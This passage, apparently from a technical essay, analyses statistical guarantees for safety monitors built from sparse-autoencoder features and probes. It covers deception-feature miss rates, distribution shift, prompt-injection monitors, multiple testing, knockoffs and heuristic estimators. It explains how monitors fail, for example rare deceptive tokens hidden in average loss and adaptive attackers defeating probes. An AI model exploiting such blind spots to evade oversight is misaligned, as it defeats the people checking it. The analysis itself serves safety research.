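The certificate is also an indirect way to bound the model's loss. The developer can measure the loss directly, which for Llama gives a bound of 5.59 bits, compared with 8.24 from the certificate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but reply that a direct bound carries no information about the SAE. However, the reconstruction gap alone shows the SAE's fidelity more clearly than the certificate does. At layer 30, the gap is at most about 1.2 bits after the sampling correction.

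Adding the terms together also counts the reconstruction damage twice, because the proxy's loss is already higher than the model's by roughly the gap, and the inequality adds the gap again. At layer 16 the certificate fails as a result, even though the proxy is about 6 bits better than a uniform guess. The failure is narrow and depends on the mismatch term, without which the floor would be 16.17 bits, below the bar. With this calibration pool, the certificate would fail however large the test sample. More calibration text might reduce the mismatch enough to pass, since at layer 30 an eightfold increase cut the mismatch rate from 25 percent to 0.3 percent.

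The pool contains 98.1 percent of the dictionary for Gemma-2B and 99.7 percent for the other two models, so a certificate for the pool is practically a certificate for the whole dictionary. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the features that had appeared at least 50 times, the Llama pool shrank to 86 percent of the dictionary. The restricted proxy's measured loss stayed at 6.21 bits, but the certificate rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits. It rose because about 89 percent of test inputs needed a feature outside the pool, and the inequality assigns each of them the full 17-bit penalty, even though the missing features made almost no difference. This worst-case accounting makes the statistical guarantee loose, as it did the proofs.

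None of the three SAEs was trained with the rule of keeping 64 features per token. Those for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B use ReLU, and the one for Llama uses TopK with 192 features. At Llama's layer 30, the number of sequences needed for the certificate to pass falls from about 774,000 with 16 features per token to about 1,000 with 128. Some of the failure at earlier layers may therefore come from keeping only a third of the features the SAE was trained to use.

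None of this guarantees anything about the deception feature. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their results don't show what any single feature means or causes. When they randomly reassigned every activation to a different feature, the reconstruction gap grew substantially, so the learned directions matter. But they point out that a dictionary without any interpretable features could react the same way. An average loss can also hide a rare failure. If deception affected one token in 10,000, a reconstruction that failed on all of those tokens would raise the average loss by at most 0.0017 bits.

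*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (February 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, argued that the sparsity of the features explains why large language models generalise. It also argued that a jump in the number of active features works as a reliable safety monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The June paper drops both claims.

### When the draws are not independent

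Tokens in the same conversation share a topic, a user and often a cause of failure, so 3 million tokens from 3,000 conversations are not 3 million independent draws. If a monitor tends to fail on whole conversations, the safe sample size is 3,000. A run with no misses then limits the share of conversations containing a miss to 0.1 percent.

Even with many readings, there may be too few independent samples for a guarantee. In one of Xueping Gao's tests, the monitor took 2,237 readings of a web-browsing agent on the test runs alone. But the calibration data contained only 23 independent task templates that should not cause an alarm. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 10 percent requires 29, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

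Counting in the wrong unit also distorts the rate. A monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per reading has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent readings. If the dependence between readings is unknown, the chance could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent.

### When the distribution changes

Both bounds apply only to the distribution the sample came from, and the stricter the limit, the smaller the shift that can break it. Suppose a monitor has passed the test for a limit of one miss per million deceptive inputs. After release, one deceptive input in 1,000 is of a new kind that the monitor always misses. Its miss rate is now about one in 1,000, or 1,000 times the certified limit, even though the other 99.9 percent of deceptive inputs come from the original distribution.

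Xueping Gao tested a monitor that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions in text returned by a tool, an attack called prompt injection. Gao used 100 independent calibration cases to choose a threshold with a certified false-alarm rate of at most 8.9 percent, but the rate was 18.7 percent on the test cases, which came from different user tasks. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though only 75 test cases could produce a false alarm. If both sets had come from the same distribution, a rate at least that high would have had a probability of about 0.2 percent.

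*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, which Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probes compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, just as an SAE feature does. Probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. New designs fixed much of this, and Google has since deployed probes of this kind. But Kramár and colleagues also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Such attackers choose the inputs, so no earlier sample represents those inputs.

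Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal computed new certificates on corrupted text. These stayed below the uniform-guess bar when they replaced 15 percent of tokens at random, and rose above it when the input was entirely random. The original certificate, computed on clean text, would not have revealed this change.

The detector's verdicts can also change while its weights stay the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size or the numerical precision flips fewer than one probe verdict in 1,000 when the probe reads the prompt. That rate is negligible for a limit of 5 percent but might not be for a limit of one in a million, so for the stricter limit the developer would have to run the test with the same hardware settings as the released system. While the model is writing, the rounding differences caused by these changes can also alter which tokens it chooses, and the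 probe then reads different text.

### When the data guide the choice

The guarantee can still hold for a threshold chosen from the data if the developer fixes the rule for choosing it in advance. Suppose the rule is to set the threshold at the lowest reading among $N$ inputs with the concept. The sample then can't contain any misses, but the exact binomial limit still holds. The miss rate at that threshold can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if all $N$ readings fall above the lowest $\varepsilon$ share of the distribution, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Xueping Gao's thresholds rest on the same argument, applied to the highest readings among safe inputs.

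The argument fails when the developer makes choices that no rule set in advance covers. A developer who picks a feature because it did well on the test set needs a correction that grows with the number of candidates. The argument also fails if the developer discards awkward examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which builds guarantees from a language model's internal states, warns against keeping only the calibration examples that the model got right, because new inputs will not have passed the same filter.

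Stopping as soon as a certificate passes is a subtler form of selection. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal checked their certificate about every 1,000 sequences and reported the first sample size at which it passed. With many checks, the chance that at least one passes by luck is higher than $\delta$, and they say that these first passes carry no joint guarantee.

Test data can also overlap with training data. In a benchmark for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Removing them barely changed the results, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

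### When the labels are wrong

The formulas assume that the labels are correct. In practice, "inputs on which the concept is present" means inputs that some person or model has marked as deceptive. If the labeller recognises only clumsy deception, the sample contains only clumsy deception, and the monitor may fail to detect anything subtler. If the labeller overlooks 1 percent of deceptive inputs and the monitor misses all of them, the true miss rate is at least 1 percent even if the monitor catches every input labelled deceptive, and more data from the same labeller will not reveal the problem.

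Errors in the other direction make a monitor look worse than it is, because a mislabelled input on which it correctly does not fire counts as a miss. Tian and colleagues checked for this by showing people 62 generated snippets on which a feature had failed to fire, mixed with snippets that did activate it and unrelated ones. The judges found 79 percent of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's usual triggers, compared with 83 percent of the snippets that did activate it. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. Most of the measured misses therefore seem to be real, at least for features with clear meanings, the only kind tested. The same check would be harder for deception, because a reader often cannot tell from the text whether a model believes what it is writing.

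### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to get a guarantee from fewer examples. Suppose the developer has readings from 99 deceptive inputs and sets the threshold at the lowest of them. If a new deceptive input comes from the same source, its reading is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 100. The chance that it ranks lowest, and is therefore missed, is at most 1 percent. The exact binomial bound requires 299 examples to give the same limit.

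Conformal prediction needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. The 1 percent miss rate is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new inputs, so a developer with an unlucky sample may have a threshold that misses far more often. With 299 examples, the developer can be 95 percent confident that their particular threshold meets the 1 percent limit. Conformal prediction also requires only exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Gao notes that exchangeability without independence is not enough for the stronger guarantee.

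Several groups have applied the method to probes. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses probes on the prompt to predict properties of a model's answer before the model writes it, and acts on a prediction only when the calibrated confidence is high enough. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses probes that classify statements as true or false, and returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with several labels signals uncertainty, and an empty set means the input resembles none of the classes.

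For a rare concept, the developer has to calibrate on that concept separately. If 1 percent of inputs are deceptive, a monitor that labels everything "honest" is right 99 percent of the time, so it meets a 99 percent guarantee over all inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* includes a version that prevents this by calibrating each label on its own examples.

### Random deletion and stable circuits

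*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling for a different purpose, to certify which components belong in a circuit. Methods for finding circuits start from a set of example inputs, and adding or removing a few examples can change the result. The researchers therefore delete each example with probability 0.6, run the method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if they are 99.9 percent confident that it appears in more than 95 percent of such runs, leave it out if it almost never appears, and otherwise abstain.

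This gives protection against changes to the examples. Suppose someone replaces one example. In 60 percent of runs the deletion step would have removed it anyway, so the replacement makes no difference there. It can affect only the other 40 percent, and a component that appeared in more than 95 percent of runs must still appear in more than 55 percent, so the majority vote cannot flip. In general, the guarantee covers $r$ changes as long as

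$$p^{\,r} \ge 1.5 - \tau,$$

where $p$ is the deletion probability and $\tau$ the required share of runs. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1. Heavier deletion protects against more changes but leaves the method fewer examples to work with, and with large example sets Anani and colleagues reached 59.

The only random step is the deletion, which the researchers carry out themselves. This ensures that the draws are independent and that their distribution cannot drift, two premises that cause trouble elsewhere. The guarantee is worst-case over changes to the example set, and its only statistical uncertainty comes from sampling the deletions.

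On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits reached 95 percent accuracy with 34 percent of the network's components, while the uncertified ones reached 83 percent accuracy with 70 percent of the components. On three language tasks with GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the uncertified ones with 38 to 75 percent fewer connections. Anani and colleagues note that the verification software behind *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* restricts that approach to small models. Their method treats the search procedure as a black box, so a developer could apply it to a procedure that picks SAE features from examples of deception. It would then certify that the choice of feature does not depend on one or two of the examples.

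## Error control when thousands of features are tested

A developer who wants a deception feature usually has to search a dictionary for one. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features and the developer has texts labelled deceptive or honest. The developer tests whether each feature's activations differ between the two groups, and counts the feature as a find if chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5 percent of the time. If no feature is related to deception, about 819 (5 percent of 16,384) will still pass. If 20 features are related and all 20 pass, the list will contain about 838 finds, 98 percent of them false.

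*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the problem in a network that had learned nothing. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of the sentences. Several correlations were significant at the 5 percent level. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond.

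### Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

Statisticians control two different error rates in such a search. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false find. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false finds in the list:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the number of finds and $V$ the number of false ones.

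The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the permitted rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent, each of the 16,384 features must pass its test at a significance level of 0.05/16,384, or about three in a million. The chance that at least one test gives a false positive cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the correction works however the features depend on one another.

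For a bound on the miss rate, the correction is surprisingly cheap. Suppose the developer runs all $M$ features on the same deceptive inputs and picks one that never misses. The zero-failure formula still holds for the chosen feature if $\delta/M$ replaces $\delta$:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/M)}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator changes from about −3.0 to −12.7, so the developer needs 4.2 times as many inputs. A 1 percent limit requires 1,264 inputs instead of 299, and a limit of one in a million requires 12.7 million instead of 3 million. Even a dictionary of a million features would require only 5.6 times as many inputs as a single feature. The developer can also avoid the correction by choosing a feature on one sample and then testing it on new inputs, 299 of them for the 1 percent limit.

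The Bonferroni correction loses more power when the aim is to discover weak associations. To count as significant, a feature would have to differ between deceptive and honest texts by about 4.7 standard errors instead of 2, so the test would miss many relevant features.

Shuffling the labels can give a less demanding threshold when features are correlated. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) randomly shuffles the labels of two groups of inputs 200 times, each time recording the largest difference in mean activation between the groups for any feature in the dictionary. Comparing each feature's real difference with these maxima accounts for the number of features tested. The maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55, the largest difference with the real labels.

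The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR instead. It ranks the features by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. It keeps the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/M$ and $q$ is the target rate. With $q = 0.1$ and 100 features kept, the cutoff is 0.00061, which is 200 times as high as Bonferroni's. Irrelevant features would produce about ten p-values that small, or a tenth of the list. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

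### How knockoffs work

All of these tests examine one feature at a time, so they also pick up features that only accompany a relevant one. If feature B is usually active alongside feature A, and A tracks deception, B will pass too, even if it adds no information once A is known. Model-X knockoffs use a stricter definition of relevance: a feature is irrelevant if it carries no further information about the label once all the other features are known. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) describes the method in three steps. Let $X_1, \dots, X_p$ be the features' activations on a text and $Y$ its label.

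1. For each text, draw a synthetic copy $\tilde X_j$ of every activation, using the activations but not the label. The copies must be such that exchanging any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ values unchanged. The copy of B is therefore correlated with A exactly as B is.
2. Compute how important each feature and each copy is for predicting the label, for example by fitting one model to all $2p$ values, and take the difference in importance, $W_j$. An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its copy, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.
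3. For a threshold $t$, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features whose $W_j$ is $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number whose $W_j$ is $-t$ or lower. Keep the features counted in $N_+(t)$ for the smallest $t$ at which

$$\frac{N_-(t) + 1}{\max(N_+(t),\, 1)} \le q.$$

The threshold works because irrelevant features fall evenly on both sides of zero, so the number of features scoring below $-t$ estimates how many irrelevant ones score above $t$. If 60 features score above $t$ and five score below $-t$, the ratio is $(5 + 1)/60$, which just meets a target of 10 percent.

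The method makes no assumption about how the label depends on the features, and its guarantee holds even if the model in step 2 is badly wrong. But the developer has to know the joint distribution of the features exactly.

### Knockoffs on sparse autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. The task was telling positive from negative film reviews, with 4,096 labelled sentences and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 3. Estimating the correlations among so many features would have required far more data, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 10 percent, the procedure selected 129 of them.

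Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false discoveries but not the number of relevant features missed. An unselected feature may be relevant but too weak to detect, or it may duplicate information in another feature.

The study also reports that the selected features' average $W$ was 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rejected ones. Some of that gap is automatic because the procedure selected the features for their high $W$. Selecting the top quarter of values from pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2.

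The cut to 512 features is a more serious limitation for a safety monitor. Ranking by average activation does not use the labels, so the statistical argument still holds, but it favours features that activate often. A deception feature that fires on one text in 10,000 would probably be cut before the test.

### When the feature distribution is only approximate

Enkhbayar treated the activations as Gaussian and generated copies to match their estimated means and covariances. This reproduces the whole distribution only if the features are Gaussian, and SAE activations are far from Gaussian. The feature with the third-highest $W$, for instance, was active on only 5.2 percent of inputs and exactly zero on the rest. A Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart. An irrelevant feature is therefore not interchangeable with its copy, and its $W_j$ may tend to be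 positive.

Barber and colleagues worked out how much such errors can matter. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of feature $j$ given the other features, and $Q_j$ the distribution used to make its copy. For $n$ texts, define

$$\kappa_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P_j(X_{ij})\,Q_j(\tilde X_{ij})}{Q_j(X_{ij})\,P_j(\tilde X_{ij})}.$$

$\kappa_j$ compares the probability of the observed data with the probability of the same data with feature $j$ and its copy swapped. When $Q_j$ is correct, $\kappa_j$ is zero. If $\kappa_j$ is below some $\kappa$ for every irrelevant feature, the FDR is at most $q e^{\kappa}$.

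With a target of 10 percent, $\kappa = 0.1$ raises the limit to 11 percent and $\kappa = 1$ raises it to 27 percent. At $\kappa = 2.3$ the limit is 100 percent, so the bound guarantees nothing. Because $\kappa_j$ adds up over the texts, an average of 0.0006 per sentence is enough to reach 2.3 with 4,096 sentences. For a feature that is often exactly zero, a Gaussian $Q_j$ makes $\kappa_j$ infinite, since a Gaussian gives any exact value zero probability.

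The bound therefore gives no information about the true FDR of Enkhbayar's list. That rate may still be acceptable, because the bound is a worst case over every possible way of computing importance, and Barber and colleagues note that actual rates may be much lower. But they also cite experiments in which copies that matched only the means and covariances failed to control the FDR for heavy-tailed data. Their theory requires $Q_j$ to be fixed independently of the test data, whereas Enkhbayar estimated the covariances from the same 4,096 sentences. *ARK* (2023) also analyzes knockoffs with an estimated distribution, and it treats a known joint distribution as a key assumption of the original method.

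The paper is inconsistent about whether its guarantee assumes normality. The abstract says the guarantee relies on a Gaussian stand-in for the true distribution, but the introduction says it holds without that assumption.

A developer could make better copies by fitting a more realistic distribution to the activations. Activations need no labels, so the developer can collect them from as much text as they can process. Barber and colleagues mention a method that trains a generative model to produce the copies. The developer could then test the whole procedure on invented labels that depend on a few chosen features, and count how many other features it selects. Enkhbayar reports one run on real labels, with one random seed and no such check.

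### Why a good list does not certify its members

Even with perfect copies, the guarantee would apply to the list of 129 features as a whole, not to any individual feature. A 10 percent FDR allows for about 13 false positives on a list of that length, without identifying them. The FDR is also an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so any one list may contain a higher proportion of false positives. Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10 percent of the 129 are false positives is therefore too strong.

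A candidate can also make the list because the evidence for other features is strong. Suppose the deception feature has a p-value of 0.0005. Under Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.00031 for a list of 50 finds and 0.00061 for a list of 100, so the feature qualifies only for the longer list. If the developer's labels happen to match 50 more features that are easy to detect, the deception feature makes the list, although the evidence for it has not changed.

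Knockoffs cannot select just one feature at a strict target, because the numerator in step 3 is at least 1. A 10 percent target therefore requires at least ten selections, and a 1 percent target at least 100. A developer who wants to rely on one feature needs family-wise control or a separate test of that feature on new data. Either way, the result applies only to the dictionary they tested, since retraining with another seed can change the feature.

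An FDR-controlled list is more useful for narrowing a search. If the developer plans to study all 129 features by hand, 13 false ones will waste some time but do little harm.

### Similar scores from trained and random networks

A correction for multiple testing removes false positives that arise by chance, but not features that really are associated with the label for an uninteresting reason. In the BERT example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a correction would eliminate the individual correlations. The harder cases are effects much larger than chance would produce but no larger than those in a random network.

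Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found many such cases in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each dictionary, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other text were the ones that activated the feature.

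The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, and nearly indistinguishable in the largest model. The random networks scored somewhat worse at 70 million parameters, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores differed between trained and random one-layer models. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well.

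In a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) with fresh noise at every occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the randomized models scored above chance because random weights still represent each word consistently, which lets an SAE find features for single words, and these are easy to describe. One feature in the randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

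In later layers, features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens than those from the random networks, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from trained networks than from random ones, and that average description scores are a poor way to detect the difference.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, followed up on this finding by comparing SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs clearly outperformed the random model's on most tests that use labelled concepts, but scored lower on one that measures whether removing selected features disrupts one concept classifier without affecting the others. Some of the trained model's advantage comes from the model rather than the SAE, because classifiers that read the raw activations were 94 percent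 accurate on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the trained language model unchanged. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start. The table compares ordinary SAEs with the best of these baselines on each measure.

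| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which inflates the score in the third row. The editing result is less damaging than it looks because it comes from the baseline whose directions could move. Those directions only had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting points, so they could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a newly learned direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the decoder frozen, the editing score was about 0.56. Full training therefore improves the dictionary, but on some standard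 tests the improvement is smaller than the high scores suggest.

### Choosing a null baseline

Each kind of baseline rules out a different explanation for a feature's success.

| What the developer randomizes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The labels | A large enough dictionary contains a match by chance |
| The feature's direction | Almost any direction in the activations would do as well |
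| The SAE's weights | Learning the dictionary adds nothing |
| The language model's weights | The wording of the text is enough, without anything the model learned |

The baseline also has to go through the same search. If the developer picked the best of 16,384 features, that feature should be compared with the best of 16,384 from a random network, not with an average one. For deception, the random network's best feature might respond only to words such as "pretend" or "secretly". If it separates the test texts as well as the developer's candidate does, the test is no evidence that the candidate tracks anything more than vocabulary.

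Beating an easy baseline is weak evidence about a feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a test that accepts a feature if some token follows its activations more than four times as often as usual. The test rejected all 16 artificial features, which included random directions, scrambled features and features that were almost never active. But removing the features it accepted had the expected effect on the model in only 45 percent of cases. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that activation data alone cannot in general determine the effect of such an intervention.

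Held-out samples can give a valid bound on a feature's miss rate even if the feature responds only to vocabulary. The baseline matters when the developer expects the feature to also detect deception that uses different words.

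## Estimating a feature's behaviour by presuming independence

A proof about the monitor may be infeasible, and some kinds of deception may be too rare to collect in large samples. A developer can still calculate a best guess at the miss rate from whatever they know about the network, treating everything else as unrelated.

Mathematicians often make estimates by presuming independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. It is extremely hard to calculate how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime, but treating the two events as independent gives an estimate of about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. This estimate is too low, because if $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance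 of being prime. Other relations between the two numbers partly offset this. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent, and the corrected figure appears to agree with actual counts.

The same method fails completely for primes that differ by 1. Multiplying the probabilities that each number is prime predicts infinitely many such pairs, which is a reasonable estimate until someone notices that one number in every pair is even. Since 2 is the only even prime, the only such pair is 2 and 3.

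### The product rule and heuristic estimators

For two uncertain quantities $X$ and $Y$ with averages $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the presumption of independence is the default rule

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The exact relation also has the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ on the right. This term is positive if $X$ and $Y$ tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The default sets it to zero, and the first correction restores it once somebody has found it.

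Covariances don't capture every relation. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin and a third quantity records whether the results match. Any two of these three quantities are independent, but together they determine the third. A developer who has checked every pair of features may therefore still miss a dependence among three or more.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into a precise procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns a best guess for $Y$, written $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. They compare it to a proof checker, which also evaluates the arguments it is given and doesn't search for its own. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid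 proof or disproof.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) illustrate this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all 20 digits have been calculated, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

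### What an estimator should satisfy

The 2022 paper proposes six requirements:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up. The estimate of $2X + 3Y$, for example, is twice the estimate of $X$ plus three times the estimate of $Y$. This is linearity.
- Anyone who can prove that $Y \ge 0$ can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. This is respect for proofs.
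- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments also leaves it unchanged.
- If no argument relates $X$ to $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of the two separate estimates.

Simple procedures can break these rules. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of the proved range, and $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 but nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of ½. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

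Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that meets all six requirements. Two of the six, on irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence, are still informal. The researchers' best attempt at an estimator for logic circuits tracks any correlations described in the arguments, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects the next argument to raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. One formal version is

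$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi') \qquad \text{whenever } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi.$$

In the square root example, this means that before anyone calculates a digit, the best guess for the estimate after the first digit is still 90.

An estimator could pass this test by recognising expressions of this form and returning the required value, without its other estimates being any better. The researchers therefore tried requiring the errors to average zero over a stated range of problems and to be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They proved that computing a linear estimator of this kind for products of normally distributed quantities is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as some counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The principle still has no satisfactory formal version.

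### Estimating the monitor's miss rate

The deception monitor is simple enough to analyse without a general estimator. Suppose each of the 100 shifts is equally likely to point up or down, and nobody has found any relation between them. The sum of the shifts then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The monitor misses when the sum falls below −1, which is five standard deviations below the average. If all 100 signs are independent, the sum approximately follows a bell curve, and the probability of a miss is about 3 in 10 million. (Counting the combinations with at least 76 downward shifts gives about 1 in 11 million, because the bell curve is not exact this far from the centre.)

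If the developer could prove that the signs were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would turn this into a guarantee. Each shift lies in an interval of width 0.04, so

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2 \times 1^2}{100 \times 0.04^2}\right) = e^{-12.5} \approx 4 \text{ in a million}.$$

This limit is about 13 times as high as the estimate, but no later discovery about the network could overturn it.

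The proof would have to cover all 100 signs jointly. Showing that no two are correlated would fix the sum's standard deviation at 0.2, but by a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, a sum with that standard deviation can still fall below −1 up to about 4 percent of the time. The estimate of 3 in 10 million therefore depends on presuming much more than a lack of correlation between pairs.

Now suppose somebody points out that 30 of the 100 features always accompany the concept and push the reading down, contributing −0.6 in total. A miss then requires the other 70 to contribute less than −0.4. Their standard deviation is $0.02 \times \sqrt{70} \approx 0.167$, so −0.4 is only about 2.4 standard deviations below their average. The estimate rises to about 0.8 percent, nearly 30,000 times the original figure.

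Only the developer's knowledge of the network has changed. Christiano and colleagues call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a new argument can overturn its conclusion. A miss rate of 0.8 percent is far above the Hoeffding limit, but it does not contradict that limit, which requires the signs to be independent, because these signs are not.

After accounting for the 30 features, the developer again presumes that the other 70 are independent. Christiano and colleagues quote a version of this rule from the mathematician Terence Tao, who accounts for any known cause of a correlation and then treats what remains as independent.

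A much weaker pattern can also change the estimate. If the average correlation between two signs is $\rho$, the variance of the sum is multiplied by $1 + 99\rho$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.28. The bell curve then gives an estimated miss rate of about 2 in 10,000, roughly 700 times the original. The developer would need roughly 40,000 inputs to detect a correlation of 0.01 in a single pair of features.

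### A heuristic estimate for a small transformer

ARC has tried this approach on the max-of-k task, for which Gross and colleagues had derived accuracy proofs. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) describes the estimator, which is applied to a transformer that takes ten different whole numbers from 1 to 64 and outputs the largest. It estimates the model's "soft accuracy", the average probability the model assigns to the right answer.

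The calculation follows the network's own steps:

1. Fix the largest number, and then the last number in the sequence. Compute from the weights how the attention scores vary, both for the largest number and for a typical other number.
2. Convert these scores into the share of attention that each number receives. This requires dividing by a total over all ten numbers, and Wu presumes that the terms in the total are independent.
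3. Add up the contributions to the score of each possible answer, presuming that they are independent too.
4. Convert the scores into a probability for the right answer, and average over all values of the largest number.

To keep the calculation short, Wu divides each distribution into ten equally likely parts and stores only the average of each part. The estimate takes about three seconds.

For the fully trained model, the estimate was 99.992 percent and the measured value was 99.990 percent. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, the cubic proof established an accuracy of at least 95.31 percent for models that were 99.92 percent accurate, and the best of the faster proofs established 70.2 percent. These results are not directly comparable, because Gross and colleagues used four numbers, allowed repeats, and counted whether the model's top answer was right.

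A close match is also easier when the model is almost perfect, since a guess of "nearly 100 percent" would do well. Wu therefore made the test harder by using 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every parameter. The estimates of their accuracy were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. That is still good for a calculation that never runs the model on an example, but the direction of the error matters for safety, and a proved lower bound can't exceed the true accuracy.

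An average error of 2.5 points is also predictable, so anyone who knew about it could improve the next estimate by subtracting 2.5. Under the principle in the 2024 paper, this should not be possible. Wu found that storing more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, so some of the error comes from storing only ten.

Requiring the numbers in each input to be different also removes an important kind of failure. The post *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of ...* describes max-of-k inputs with many 62s and a single 63. The model gives the 63 more attention than any one 62, but the 62s can receive more in total. At the ratio Gross and colleagues found, about 3.4 to 1 between neighbouring numbers, a 63 among nineteen 62s would receive only about 15 percent of the attention. If all the numbers are different, the largest always receives at least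 70 percent. Each extra 62 does little harm alone, but their effects add up because they all act in the same direction, as the shifts do in the monitor example.

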